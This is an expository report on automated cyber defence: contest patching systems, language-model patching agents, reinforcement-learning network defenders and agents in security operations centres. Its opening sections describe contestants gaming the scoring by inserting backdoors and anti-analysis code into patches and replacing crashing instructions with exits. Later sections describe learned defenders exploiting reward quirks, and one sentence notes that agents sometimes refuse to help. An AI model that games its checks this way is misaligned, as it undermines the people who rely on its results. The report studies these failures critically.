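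In the qualifier, Trail of Bits' system stopped attacks on 94 of the 131 programs, but only 56 of those still worked fully, while 30 worked in part and 8 didn't work at all. The patched programs were also slow. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) gives the company's estimate of its score as 106, which would have put it second. The official score was 21.36, and the company came ninth and missed the final. DARPA had kept its performance measure secret so that nobody could exploit it, and Trail of Bits had worked on reducing memory use, but the problem was processing time. Price and colleagues now think the secrecy was a mistake.

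Teams also got around the performance penalty despite the secrecy. The organizers wanted targeted repairs and expected generic defenses to use enough extra time and memory to lose points. But the test programs were so small that almost any change would have appeared to add a lot of overhead. To allow for this, the organizers padded each program with a PDF file and a calculation that read through it, neither of which the service needed. Teams found they could remove the padding and use the freed time and memory for generic defenses. Many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suspected that the padding was there to reward tools that could remove it. Whether or not that was the intent, a good performance score was no evidence that a system had diagnosed the flaw.

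At least one team in the qualifier used a cruder method. Only a crash counted as a successful attack, so when the team's system found an instruction that crashed the program, it replaced that instruction with an orderly exit. If the mail server were patched this way, anyone could shut it down by sending a long username.

Several teams also put back doors in their own patches, in case a rival copied them. Mechanical Phish added one to every patched program it fielded, along with code that interfered with analysis tools and froze the organizers' live display. The rules allowed all of this, and it made sense in the game. No company would knowingly install such a patch, but it earned full marks under the scoring rule as long as the service worked and nobody broke in.

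### How far the results carried beyond the contest

The contest is good evidence that a machine can find and block some memory flaws in small programs it has never seen. In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the program, called the result "clear proof of principle", which is about right. The contest is weaker evidence that a machine can judge when to install a repair. The systems made many of their worst mistakes in that decision, and the best strategy depended on how often rivals would attack, which nobody knew in advance.

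Much of the systems' safety also came from the competition setting. They could do little besides replace a program, change a traffic filter or launch an attack through the organizers. Most teams didn't use the filters because they couldn't predict how much the filters would slow their services. If a patch failed, the system could restore the original program, and because programs in DECREE stored no files, a bad patch couldn't damage old records. On a mail server, which does store records, a bad patch could corrupt a night's mail, and reinstalling the old program wouldn't recover it.

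Each service also came with thousands of tests written by someone who knew exactly what it should do. Even so, availability was hard to measure. In a service's first round, before anyone could patch it, every team ran the same program and should have received the same score. Team Shellphish found that the averages for these rounds varied from 0.982 to 0.999, enough to change the order of some teams below Mayhem.

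Real software posed more basic problems. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their rewriting method would work well on large programs such as browsers, and they could not guarantee that it preserved a program's behavior. Goodman and Dinaburg used the Trail of Bits system to audit zlib, a widely used compression library, for Mozilla, but people first had to adapt zlib to run on DECREE and write small programs to exercise its functions. The audit involved no automatic patching and found no memory flaws, as expected for such a well-tested library. DARPA's next contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and involved language models, moved to real open-source software.

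Company networks are even harder to patch automatically. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* describes networks whose owners forbid even routine scanning because it might crash an old server that has some important but unknown function. An automatic patcher has no test suite for that server, and perhaps no copy of the original software to restore if a patch fails.

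The day after its win, Mayhem competed against 14 human teams in the annual capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The organizers had adopted DARPA's format so that it could take part. Mayhem came last, as Walker had predicted, but was less than 2% behind the team above it. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) lists 72,047 points for Mayhem and 113,555 for the winners. The US military later adopted Mayhem to find flaws in its software. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports a $45 million contract to expand that work. It also reports that Brumley described the tool as an aid to human experts, not a replacement for them.

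## Did language models make automatic patches more trustworthy?

Language models let machines patch large, real programs instead of the miniature ones they patched in 2016. The patches are still hard to trust, because many pass every automatic test but are wrong. Much of the evidence comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for cyber reasoning systems that ran from 2023 to 2025. These systems fall between narrow tools and general-purpose agents. Their language models could investigate a flaw in ways nobody had listed in advance, but they delivered patches, which people can test and read before installing.

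### How the final worked

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025. The fullest analysis is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the systems' code and the organizers' database. Many of these researchers were on the winning team, but organizers and members of two other teams also contributed to the analysis.

The final ran for about 143 hours. Each system could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, so a single failure could stop a system permanently (*PatchIsland*, 2026). The organizers sent out 48 scored challenges based on 24 real open-source projects in C and Java, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. The challenges contained 63 known flaws. Most were handmade variations on old ones, so that a model couldn't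 reproduce a published fix.

A system could earn up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability (an input that triggers the flaw) and up to 6 for a patch. It could also judge warnings from other tools and link its findings on a flaw into a single report, but it lost points if any link was wrong. The organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs as well as their own, which was a stricter check than the one used in 2016.

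The organizers also penalized inaccuracy. They multiplied each challenge's total by

1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of the system's counted submissions that were accurate. The penalty was mild at first. Suppose a system has earned 8 points on a challenge with one correct proof and one correct patch, and could guess at a patch for a second flaw, worth 6 points. If the guess is wrong, r falls to 2/3 and the system loses 1/81 of its 8 points, or about 0.1. The guess therefore pays if it has better than a 1-in-60 chance of being right. Four wrong guesses would cost 20% of the points. The maintainers who look after a real project, and who would have to read all these guesses, would want much better odds.

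### 54 flaws found, 43 patched

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, or 80% of those they found. On the day of the awards, Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported these results as 77% and 61% of 70 flaws, and CyberScoop published the same percentages. The organizers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although the corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), in one place describes it as a share of the flaws "identified".

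In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The two rounds used different challenges and rules, so only part of the increase is due to better systems. The totals also combine seven systems, but a company would probably install only one. Team Atlanta's winning system produced 31 accurate patches, and the runner-up produced 19.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the systems patched 11, all in Java projects. Three of those patches were for flaws that no system had triggered. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct real flaws, 12 of them patched. *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's later account of how the flaws were disclosed, gives 27, all of which engineers reproduced. The later counts are probably higher because there was more time to sort and reproduce the crashes.

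Some of the 27 were not security problems. The documentation of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of exception, so a file that only causes one isn't an attack by the project's standards. A cyber reasoning system that doesn't take the documentation into account can't distinguish these exceptions from security problems.

### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published before the results came out, described how the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace or supplement traditional tools, and about how much risk to take with submissions. The second- and third-placed systems differed on both questions.

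Trail of Bits built Buttercup as a fixed sequence of steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. One agent worked out the cause of the crash, a second collected the relevant code, a third wrote the patch, and a fourth studied failed attempts and suggested corrections. The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed they were unnecessary when the problem was divided well. Buttercup attempted a patch only when it had an input that triggered the flaw.

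RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, gave its agents more freedom. They read the code to identify suspected flaws, chose which ones to pursue, tried to trigger them and wrote the patches. An agent working on a patch could query a second agent about the code. RoboDuck could also patch a suspected flaw that it had never triggered, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes and checking how well its other patches were doing.

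Buttercup and RoboDuck produced almost the same number of accurate patches, 19 and 20, but RoboDuck submitted 43 inaccurate ones to Buttercup's 5. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures in the table, this difference seems to have had more to do with patching unproven flaws than with how much freedom the agents had.

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate | Patched flaws it had not triggered? |
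|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 84% | No |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 24 | 79% | No |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 63 | 32% | Yes |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23% | Yes |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75% | No |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33% | Yes |

The four teams that always waited for a proof before patching got 84% of their patches right (64 of 76), compared with 28% (35 of 126) for the other three. Without a proof to test against, even a capable model's patch is partly a guess. The comparison is rough because the other three teams also had proofs for many of the flaws they patched.

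In this table, a patch counted as inaccurate if it failed to apply, build or stop the known attacks. A patch that stopped the attacks but failed the project's functional tests counted as neutral and left the team's accuracy unchanged, so accuracy doesn't fully measure correctness.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

To learn how often passing patches are wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to two simpler agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received an input that triggered each flaw, so they only had to repair it. Automatic checks tested whether each patched program compiled, no longer failed on that input and passed the project's own tests. Two experts then read the patches that passed.

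Experts judged 37.7% of the Claude Code patches that passed the checks to be wrong, and 45.6% of MultiRetrieval's. Claude Code had passing patches for 53 flaws and MultiRetrieval for 57, so the percentages correspond to 20 and 26 wrong patches, leaving 33 and 31 flaws correctly repaired. If an owner had installed every patch that passed, about two in five would have been wrong, with no warning.

A machine can check that a patch is plausible, meaning that it compiles, passes the tests and stops the known crash, but it cannot fully check that the patch is correct. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls this problem "partial verifiability". To narrow the gap, the finalists Shellphish and Fuzzing Brain fuzzed the patched program again to look for new crashes, and three teams had a language model judge the patches. According to an earlier version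 of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the finalists' systems had less trouble with plausible but incorrect patches than the two simpler agents did.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten combinations of agent and model, all current in February 2026. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, and about 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest repaired 36, with about 40% of passing patches wrong. These results improve on those from a year earlier, and the comparison may understate the improvement because the older agents had three runs at each flaw and the newer ones had one.

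The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of error, and some patches had more than one type. The most common error, with 55 cases, was changing what the program does. Several agents correctly added a check for missing data but also made the function return early, which skipped the rest of its work.

In another 38 cases, the agent addressed the symptom but not the cause. Some agents responded to a memory overflow by enlarging the memory area without correcting the miscalculation that caused it. On the mail server, this would mean setting aside 2,000 bytes for a username. The 1,000-character name would no longer crash the server, and the automatic checks would pass, but a name of 2,001 characters would still overflow.

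Another 28 patches had a guard that was too weak. One flaw let a file make the program reserve enormous amounts of memory, and some agents set a limit too high to prevent this. In 15 cases the patch used the wrong function or type of data. A flaw in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, came from relying on a packet's stated length, which the attacker chooses. Many agents still used that length in their patches.

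Another 15 patches used the wrong protection. One planted flaw was a variant of a famous flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. It lets logged text make the program look up data on a remote server. Many agents restricted these lookups to approved protocols, but the correct fix was to disable them. The reviewers disagreed about 4 more patches, so even expert review doesn't always establish whether a patch is correct.

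Better functional tests might catch many patches of the first kind. Catching the others mostly requires a new attack on the patched program, so it helped that the organizers of the final tested every patch against proofs from all the teams.

Choosing between patches can help too. Team Atlanta gave a language model several patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the checks, and asked it to pick the best. The patches it picked were almost always at least as good overall as those from the best single agent. Three candidates worked about as well as ten, presumably because most of the benefit comes from comparing a clean repair with a clumsy one.

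Later work has confirmed that stopping a crash is weak evidence of a repair. *PatchBench* (2026), by Shen, Li and colleagues, consists of 213 patching tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Vaughan (2026), in an article also titled *PatchBench*, reports that checking only whether the crash stops makes agents look 1.83 times as successful, on average, as they are under fuller checks. At that ratio, nearly half of the apparent repairs are wrong. About one in four of the agents' fixes was a memorized copy of the developers' patch, and such copies are little evidence of how the agents would handle a flaw nobody has fixed yet.

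### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits, mainly because its system kept running. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases, and their logs show no activity from Buttercup after the third or from RoboDuck after the fourth. Team Atlanta was already ahead by then but built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped.

Other teams had equally mundane problems. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 proofs for one flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws, but a bug in its submission software left it with 14.2 points for patches, compared with Team Atlanta's 171. Wireshark compiles into 47 test programs of about 21 gigabytes each, enough to fill a system's disks. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, causes a crash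 only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded a valid proof.

Many of the flaws were not especially difficult to find or repair. In the laboratory, ordinary fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63, and Claude Code could repair 33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three. Those among them from Team Atlanta have some interest in this conclusion, since it reflects well on their engineering, but the logs support it.

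Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the penalty, it would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Of the eight combined reports that the organizers rejected, seven contained a patch that didn't work.

The scores are therefore poor evidence about which way of using language models is best. A low score may be due to a weak method or a crashed server, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell which because the teams' logs were incomplete. They also did not test the systems' components under equal conditions. The crashes are still useful evidence for a company, because a patching system that stops on the third day leaves flaws unrepaired, and staff who have stopped checking may not notice.

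### Patching agents and their reviewers in 2026

AI companies now offer their own patching agents. OpenAI's Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Aardvark*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the agent scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. According to it-daily, the agent's work on well-known open-source projects led to 14 entries in the public CVE catalog of software flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a similar tool that scans code and suggests patches.

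Google's CodeMender agent checks its own patches with a language-model judge and tries again if the judge finds a fault. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the agent in October 2025, it said that human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. According to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in six months, including some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines. The 72 accepted fixes are encouraging, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many patches reviewers or maintainers rejected.

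Finalists from the AI Cyber Challenge have also used their systems on real software. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain's system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta's tools have found 25, of which maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more. These figures show that maintainers take the findings seriously, but they are weaker evidence that the patches can be trusted, because a maintainer can accept a report and write a different repair.

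People still do most of the reviewing. After the final, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced every real flaw before anyone reported it, to avoid adding to the poor-quality reports maintainers already receive. According to it-daily, maintainers told OpenAI that they had plenty of reports.

Reviewing patches is slower than writing them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three runs of Claude Code over all 63 flaws cost about $120 in model fees, and checking the results by hand took a person-week. DARPA advertised a cost of about $152 per competition task, but that figure covers successful submissions of every kind and excludes human review. Trail of Bits (2025) put Buttercup's total spending at $39,600, or about $2,100 for each of its 19 successful patches.

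In an undated tally, Trail of Bits counted 2,055 reported issues and 679 patches from its work on 72 open-source codebases. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were still open. The remaining 1,376 issues had no patch. Agents could probably write patches for most of them within days, but if maintainers merged everything that passed the tests, an error rate of 20% would put about 275 wrong patches into software that other people rely on.

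## What do defenders trained in simulators learn to do?

Learned defenders respond to an intruder already inside the network by cleaning, rebuilding and isolating computers, whereas patching systems only repair programs. A learned defender learns to choose actions by trial and error, so researchers have to run it to find out what it does. It mostly does whatever raises its score, which can mean rebuilding healthy computers or leaving an important server undefended.

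### One step at a time in CAGE 2

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) explains how researchers apply it to networks. The network's state is everything that is true of it at a given moment. The state is far too large to use directly, since one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte. The defender instead receives an observation, a short list of numbers such as whether a sensor has detected anything on each computer. It picks an action, and the simulator returns a new observation and a reward, a number that is higher when the defense is going well. The network resets after each full run of these steps, called an episode.

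The defender's policy is its rule for choosing an action, given an observation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The first choices are close to random. Actions that tend to lead to higher totals become more likely, and after thousands of episodes the policy settles.

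The usual example is CAGE 2, the second in a series of public contests for automated defenders. It runs on CybORG, a simulator that reduces each computer to a few properties. The network has 13 computers: five for ordinary users, three enterprise servers, the defender's own machine and four in an operational section. The attacker starts on a user's computer and tries to disrupt the operational server, which it can reach only through the enterprise servers.

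The observation is 52 bits long, four for each computer. The defender has 145 actions of six types. It can do nothing, monitor the network, analyze a computer, remove an intruder who has only ordinary access, restore a computer from a clean copy, or set up a decoy service.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the reward for each step as

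reward = −0.1 × (ordinary computers held − 1) − (servers held) − (restore) − 10 × (disruption),

where "held" means under the attacker's control, and the last two terms are 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible total is zero. If the mail server were one of the enterprise servers, an intruder who held it for five steps would cost 5 points. Restoring it would cost 1 point and interrupt the mail for a step.

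*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines the first- and third-placed defenders from the contest. Both defenders usually cleared an intruder within a step or two, and decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would have given immediate full control of a computer.

Much of their other activity was useless. About 56% of the winner's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, and fewer than one in 200 of those attempts targeted a computer where removal could work. The scoring rule doesn't penalize removal attempts, so training did not discourage them. It does penalize restores, but about two-thirds of the winner's restores were on computers where removal would have worked equally well.

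### A policy that fits only one network

The action list grows with the network. Mujtaba and colleagues' versions of CAGE 2 have 178 actions for 16 computers and 673 for 61, which fit a formula of 11 actions for each computer plus two for the whole network. A standard policy is a neural network with one input for each number in the observation and one output for each action. If the company adds a fourteenth computer, the observation grows to 56 bits and the list to 156 actions, but the trained policy has no inputs or outputs for the new machine.

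A policy whose outputs refer to particular computers usually needs retraining when the network changes, even if the number of computers stays the same. An output that means "restore the third enterprise server" reflects what that server was connected to during training. By contrast, an administrator can adapt a filter to a new network by editing its rules. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes earlier work on three variants of CAGE 2 that had to train a separate defender for each.

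Newer designs represent the network as a graph of connected machines and apply the same learned calculation to every machine. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) combined this approach with a short action list that stays the same size on any network, and deployed copies of one defender on parts of a network that differed in size and layout. This makes it easier to add computers, but it doesn't help the defender with attackers unlike those it trained against.

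### Simple rewards and engineered ones

Hicks and colleagues think the way researchers set up the task is a bigger obstacle than the learning algorithms. The reward is a large part of that setup. Most simulators use an engineered reward with many penalties, like CAGE 2's. This gives the defender frequent feedback, but someone has to decide how many compromised laptops are as bad as one rebuilt server.

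Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether the engineering helps, using two simulators. Yawning Titan treats a network as connected nodes. In these experiments, the network was a line of 2 to 50 nodes, and an attacker entered at a fixed point. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed. For each setting, they trained 25 defenders separately and ran each for 1,000 episodes.

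To compare defenders trained on different rewards, they counted compromised machines. Even that takes some care, because the attacker and the defender move in turn within each step. If the attacker takes over a node and the defender restores it before the step ends, the usual evaluation records nothing. Bates and colleagues therefore defined a ground-truth score for each step:

score = max(machines compromised during the step, machines compromised at its end).

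A defender can earn a high reward and still protect the network poorly. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the simplest reward earned a perfect 100 points per episode, but the ground-truth score shows that the attacker broke into a node in about nine steps out of ten.

In the table, lower numbers are better.

| Reward used in training | Yawning Titan: average score | MiniCAGE: average score | MiniCAGE: score in worst 5% of cases | MiniCAGE: disruptions of the operational server per episode |
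|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 when the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| +1 when safe, −1 at the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| −1 at the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| −1 for each compromised node | 6.29 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Engineered, with several penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

In Yawning Titan, the two reward functions that rewarded a safe network produced clearly safer policies than the engineered reward function. The one that penalized only the worst outcome did badly, because a defender rarely receives the penalty as it improves and so has little left to learn from.

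The MiniCAGE results are much less clear. Defenders trained on the simplest reward did slightly better on average, but their worst cases were worse and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. But the attacker gained full control of an enterprise server only 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the engineered reward. This is probably because the engineered reward penalizes a restore as much as leaving a user's computer compromised for ten steps. Defenders trained on it mostly restored enterprise servers, while those trained on the simplest reward mostly restored users' computers, and the attacker seldom got any further. Bates and colleagues think sacrificing the enterprise servers to protect one target would be untenable in practice, though a power company might accept it if its operational server controls a substation.

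Neither reward produced a defender that most companies would want. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained on the engineered reward made 86 restores per 100 steps, and those trained on the simplest reward made 66. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the simplest reward restored a node at every step. That is the best possible policy there because the ground-truth score doesn't account for the people who use the machines. On a real mail server, constant restoring would keep intruders out only by stopping mail delivery.

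The advantage of simple rewards also depends on the simulator. Each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so even an untrained defender earns some reward. The simulator also has a complete record of which machines are compromised, which a company often lacks. Attackers and defenders take turns in the simulator, but real attackers don't wait for the defender to move. When Bates and colleagues randomized the order of moves in Yawning Titan, the average number of compromised nodes rose from 0.9 to 4.5 with the best reward and from 5.7 to 13.2 with the engineered reward.

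### An audit of CAGE 4

CAGE 4, the fourth contest, is more like a company's network. Five defending agents share the work, the team loses points when simulated users can't do their jobs, and actions take time (a restore lasts five steps). *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the simulator and two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Later research uses these two most for comparison because their code is public. KEEP came fifth in the contest.

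The audit found that the simulator silently discards any command to an agent that is still busy with an earlier action. If the discarded command is a restore, the team still loses one point. The contest's documented observation doesn't include whether an agent is busy, so a defender built on it must track this itself.

KEEP and H-MARL both check before they act. When Rice and colleagues turned the check off, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −287 and H-MARL's from −136 to −282. H-MARL's agents carried out the same actions with and without the check in all 100 episodes, so its score fell even though its defense had not changed. A defender that trains without the check may learn to avoid restores partly because it is penalized for restores that never happened.

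Even with the check on, the penalty for restores makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. Nearly all of these restores ran, and penalizing the downtime is reasonable, but the contest's published reward tables don't list the penalty. The penalty accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so most of H-MARL's lead comes from restoring fewer computers. KEEP made about 77 restores per episode, and only 46% of them were on computers the attacker still held just before the restore finished.

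Scores also vary by chance. KEEP's policy gives each action a probability, and the program draws an action at random using those probabilities. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's episodes to these draws, with an uncertainty range of 72% to nearly 100%. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 simulated networks differed by as much as 14.9 points, while less than 5 points separated the contest's top two entries. An operator could make KEEP repeatable by always taking the most probable action, but its average loss would almost triple, to 552. Traffic filters that match signatures are repeatable without this loss of performance.

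Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its published training program, changing only the random starting point. The three trained versions had average scores of −190, −219 and −317.

Changing the attacker had the largest effect. Rice and colleagues kept the standard attacker's list of actions but changed how often it chose each one, so that it took control faster, returned to computers it already held and spent more of its time causing damage. KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, both about sixfold. Part of the increase was unavoidable because this attacker does more harm to any network. But adding a simple rule that was given the exact list of compromised computers recovered 67% of KEEP's extra loss and 59% of H-MARL's. No real defender has that information, but the result suggests that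 much of the extra damage was preventable.

### Setting priorities after training

A company's priority may be protecting its customers' data one week and keeping its website running the next. Mujtaba and colleagues studied whether an operator can give a trained defender such priorities. They added a login server, a database server and a web server to CAGE 2 and left all three out of the reward. They then linked the operator's priorities to these servers, with confidentiality covering the login and database servers, integrity covering the login and web servers, and availability covering all three.

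A defender trained only on the ordinary reward never took an action that served any of the three priorities. This is unsurprising, since protecting those servers earned it nothing, but a defender could also neglect any server that a company forgets to include in the reward.

The researchers tried two main remedies. They retrained the defender with a bonus for protecting the chosen servers, or they left it as it was and mixed its policy with a second one that favored those servers:

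mixed policy = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × priority policy.

An operator can change α, a number from 0 to 1, without retraining. In an adaptive version, α is 0 until the attacker damages a priority server and 1 while the damage lasts. The table shows the results for confidentiality on the network of 16 computers.

| Defender | Steps with an action that serves the priority | Ordinary reward | Weighted damage to the three servers |
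|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary reward only | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority policy only (α = 1) | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |

Retraining worked best on this small network. The priority policy alone did worse on the ordinary reward than a defender that only watched. The adaptive version did barely better than an equal mixture, partly because it reacts only after damage has begun.

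The mixtures had the advantage on larger networks. With 46 computers, the retrained defender's score for serving availability fell from 89% to 6%, while the mixtures' scores barely changed. The priority policy was the most dependable part of the system and the part most like a playbook. It can't degrade in the same way as the retrained defender because it isn't learned. It ranks actions by a formula that the researchers wrote, and a handwritten rule also determines when the adaptive version switches.

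"Availability" also has a narrow meaning here. It counts harm from the attacker but not from the defender's own restores, which the ordinary reward penalizes. An operator who asks for availability will get a defender that prioritizes three servers and may take other machines offline to protect them.

### From the simulator to a running network

Hicks and colleagues describe two gaps between simulators and reality. The virtualization gap arises because simulated computers, users and attackers behave differently from real ones. The modeling gap comes from reducing a network's continuous activity to short observations, a list of actions, fixed time steps and a single reward. Either gap can lead a defender to learn quirks of the simulator, such as CAGE 4's penalty for discarded commands or the fixed order of moves in Yawning Titan.

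A policy can lose some of its performance as soon as it runs outside the simulator it was trained in. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) cite a 66% success rate for policies trained in the original CybORG simulator and run on its matching emulator, which uses real software on virtual machines. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved trained attackers between simulators. In one transfer, the attackers' win rate fell from 60.5% in the original simulator to 45.2% in the new one, although transfers between closely matched simulators caused no loss. Attackers and defenders may not transfer equally well, so the attacker results are only indirect evidence about defense.

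The most informative test of a complete defender is in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines with real operating systems, where simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. In each two-hour attack, an automated attacker either explored widely or took the fastest path to the payroll server. The table gives the average combined cost of the attack and the defense.

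| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Handwritten rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, trained on perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned, trained with some false and missed alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Training with imperfect alerts produced the best automated defender, which beat the handwritten rule against both attackers. But against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to half the losses of using that defender. The defender took services offline, the researchers had set a high value on availability, and this attacker reached few valuable machines. A machine that did nothing would also have placed third in the Cyber Grand Challenge, where defending similarly took services offline.

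False alerts caused most of the harm. While the simulated employees were working, the system had a 3.3% chance every half-minute of falsely reporting any given attack step, or about eight false reports of each step in two hours. The learned defenders responded to too many of them. The five people who did the same job were far better at ignoring false alerts, though five is a small sample. Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is still far from practical for a real organization.

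Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender without a simulator, directly on eight virtual machines running real software with known flaws. To save time, the defender also built a predictive model of the network and practiced on that. After three days, its losses were about half those of two standard learning methods. But the attackers followed scripts and the users were simulated. Training on a production network would be riskier, because the defender learns by trial and error and each error could disconnect somebody's computer.

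Simulators are still useful for comparing policies under identical conditions and make it easy to discover problems such as a defender that restores a machine at every step. A bad result is a good reason not to deploy a defender, but a good result is much weaker evidence in favor of deployment because it doesn't account for how often the company's own alerts are wrong, how an outage would affect its users, or how an attacker would adapt.

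Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning. A company or a military could be running one without saying so, but nobody has published evidence. Many companies already let playbooks isolate computers without human approval, so a general reluctance to automate is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An administrator can read a playbook and estimate how often it will be wrong on the company's own network, but nobody can yet do either for a learned defender.

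## How well do general-purpose agents defend live networks?

Unlike learned defenders, agents built on language models already work on real networks. They don't need retraining when a company adds a computer, because they can read about it in the logs. In competitions against human hackers, teams of agents have done about as well as a mid-ranked team of strong students. In security operations centers, they have been useful for investigations, but the case for letting them isolate computers or disable accounts without approval is much weaker. They also sometimes refuse to help at all.

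### How an agent investigates an alert

An agent works in a loop. It reads an alert, forms a hypothesis about the cause, runs a search or command to test it, reads the result and decides what to do next. For example, the agent might first suspect that the strange connection to the mail server is an attack. It then searches last month's logs and finds the same address sending the same overlong username every night at three. That looks more like a scheduled script, so the agent looks up the address and finds that it belongs to the supplier. If the logs had shown the mail server contacting an unknown machine right after the connection, the agent would probably have searched the server for an intruder.

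Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an agent of this kind for the security operations center of a large university (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The agent checks an outside address against services that track malicious activity and searches the center's logs for the internal address that contacted it. It then works out which device was using that internal address at the time and who owns the device. Each query depends on the answer to the previous one. Finally, the agent drafts a report, and an analyst decides whether to close the case.

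An agent that only investigates needs only read access to logs and records. Banstola and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of functions that cannot change the center's systems, so a failed run wastes the investigation but does no other damage. An agent that also has to contain intrusions needs accounts that can change firewall rules, disable users and administer every machine it may have to isolate or repair.

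### How the collegiate competitions keep score

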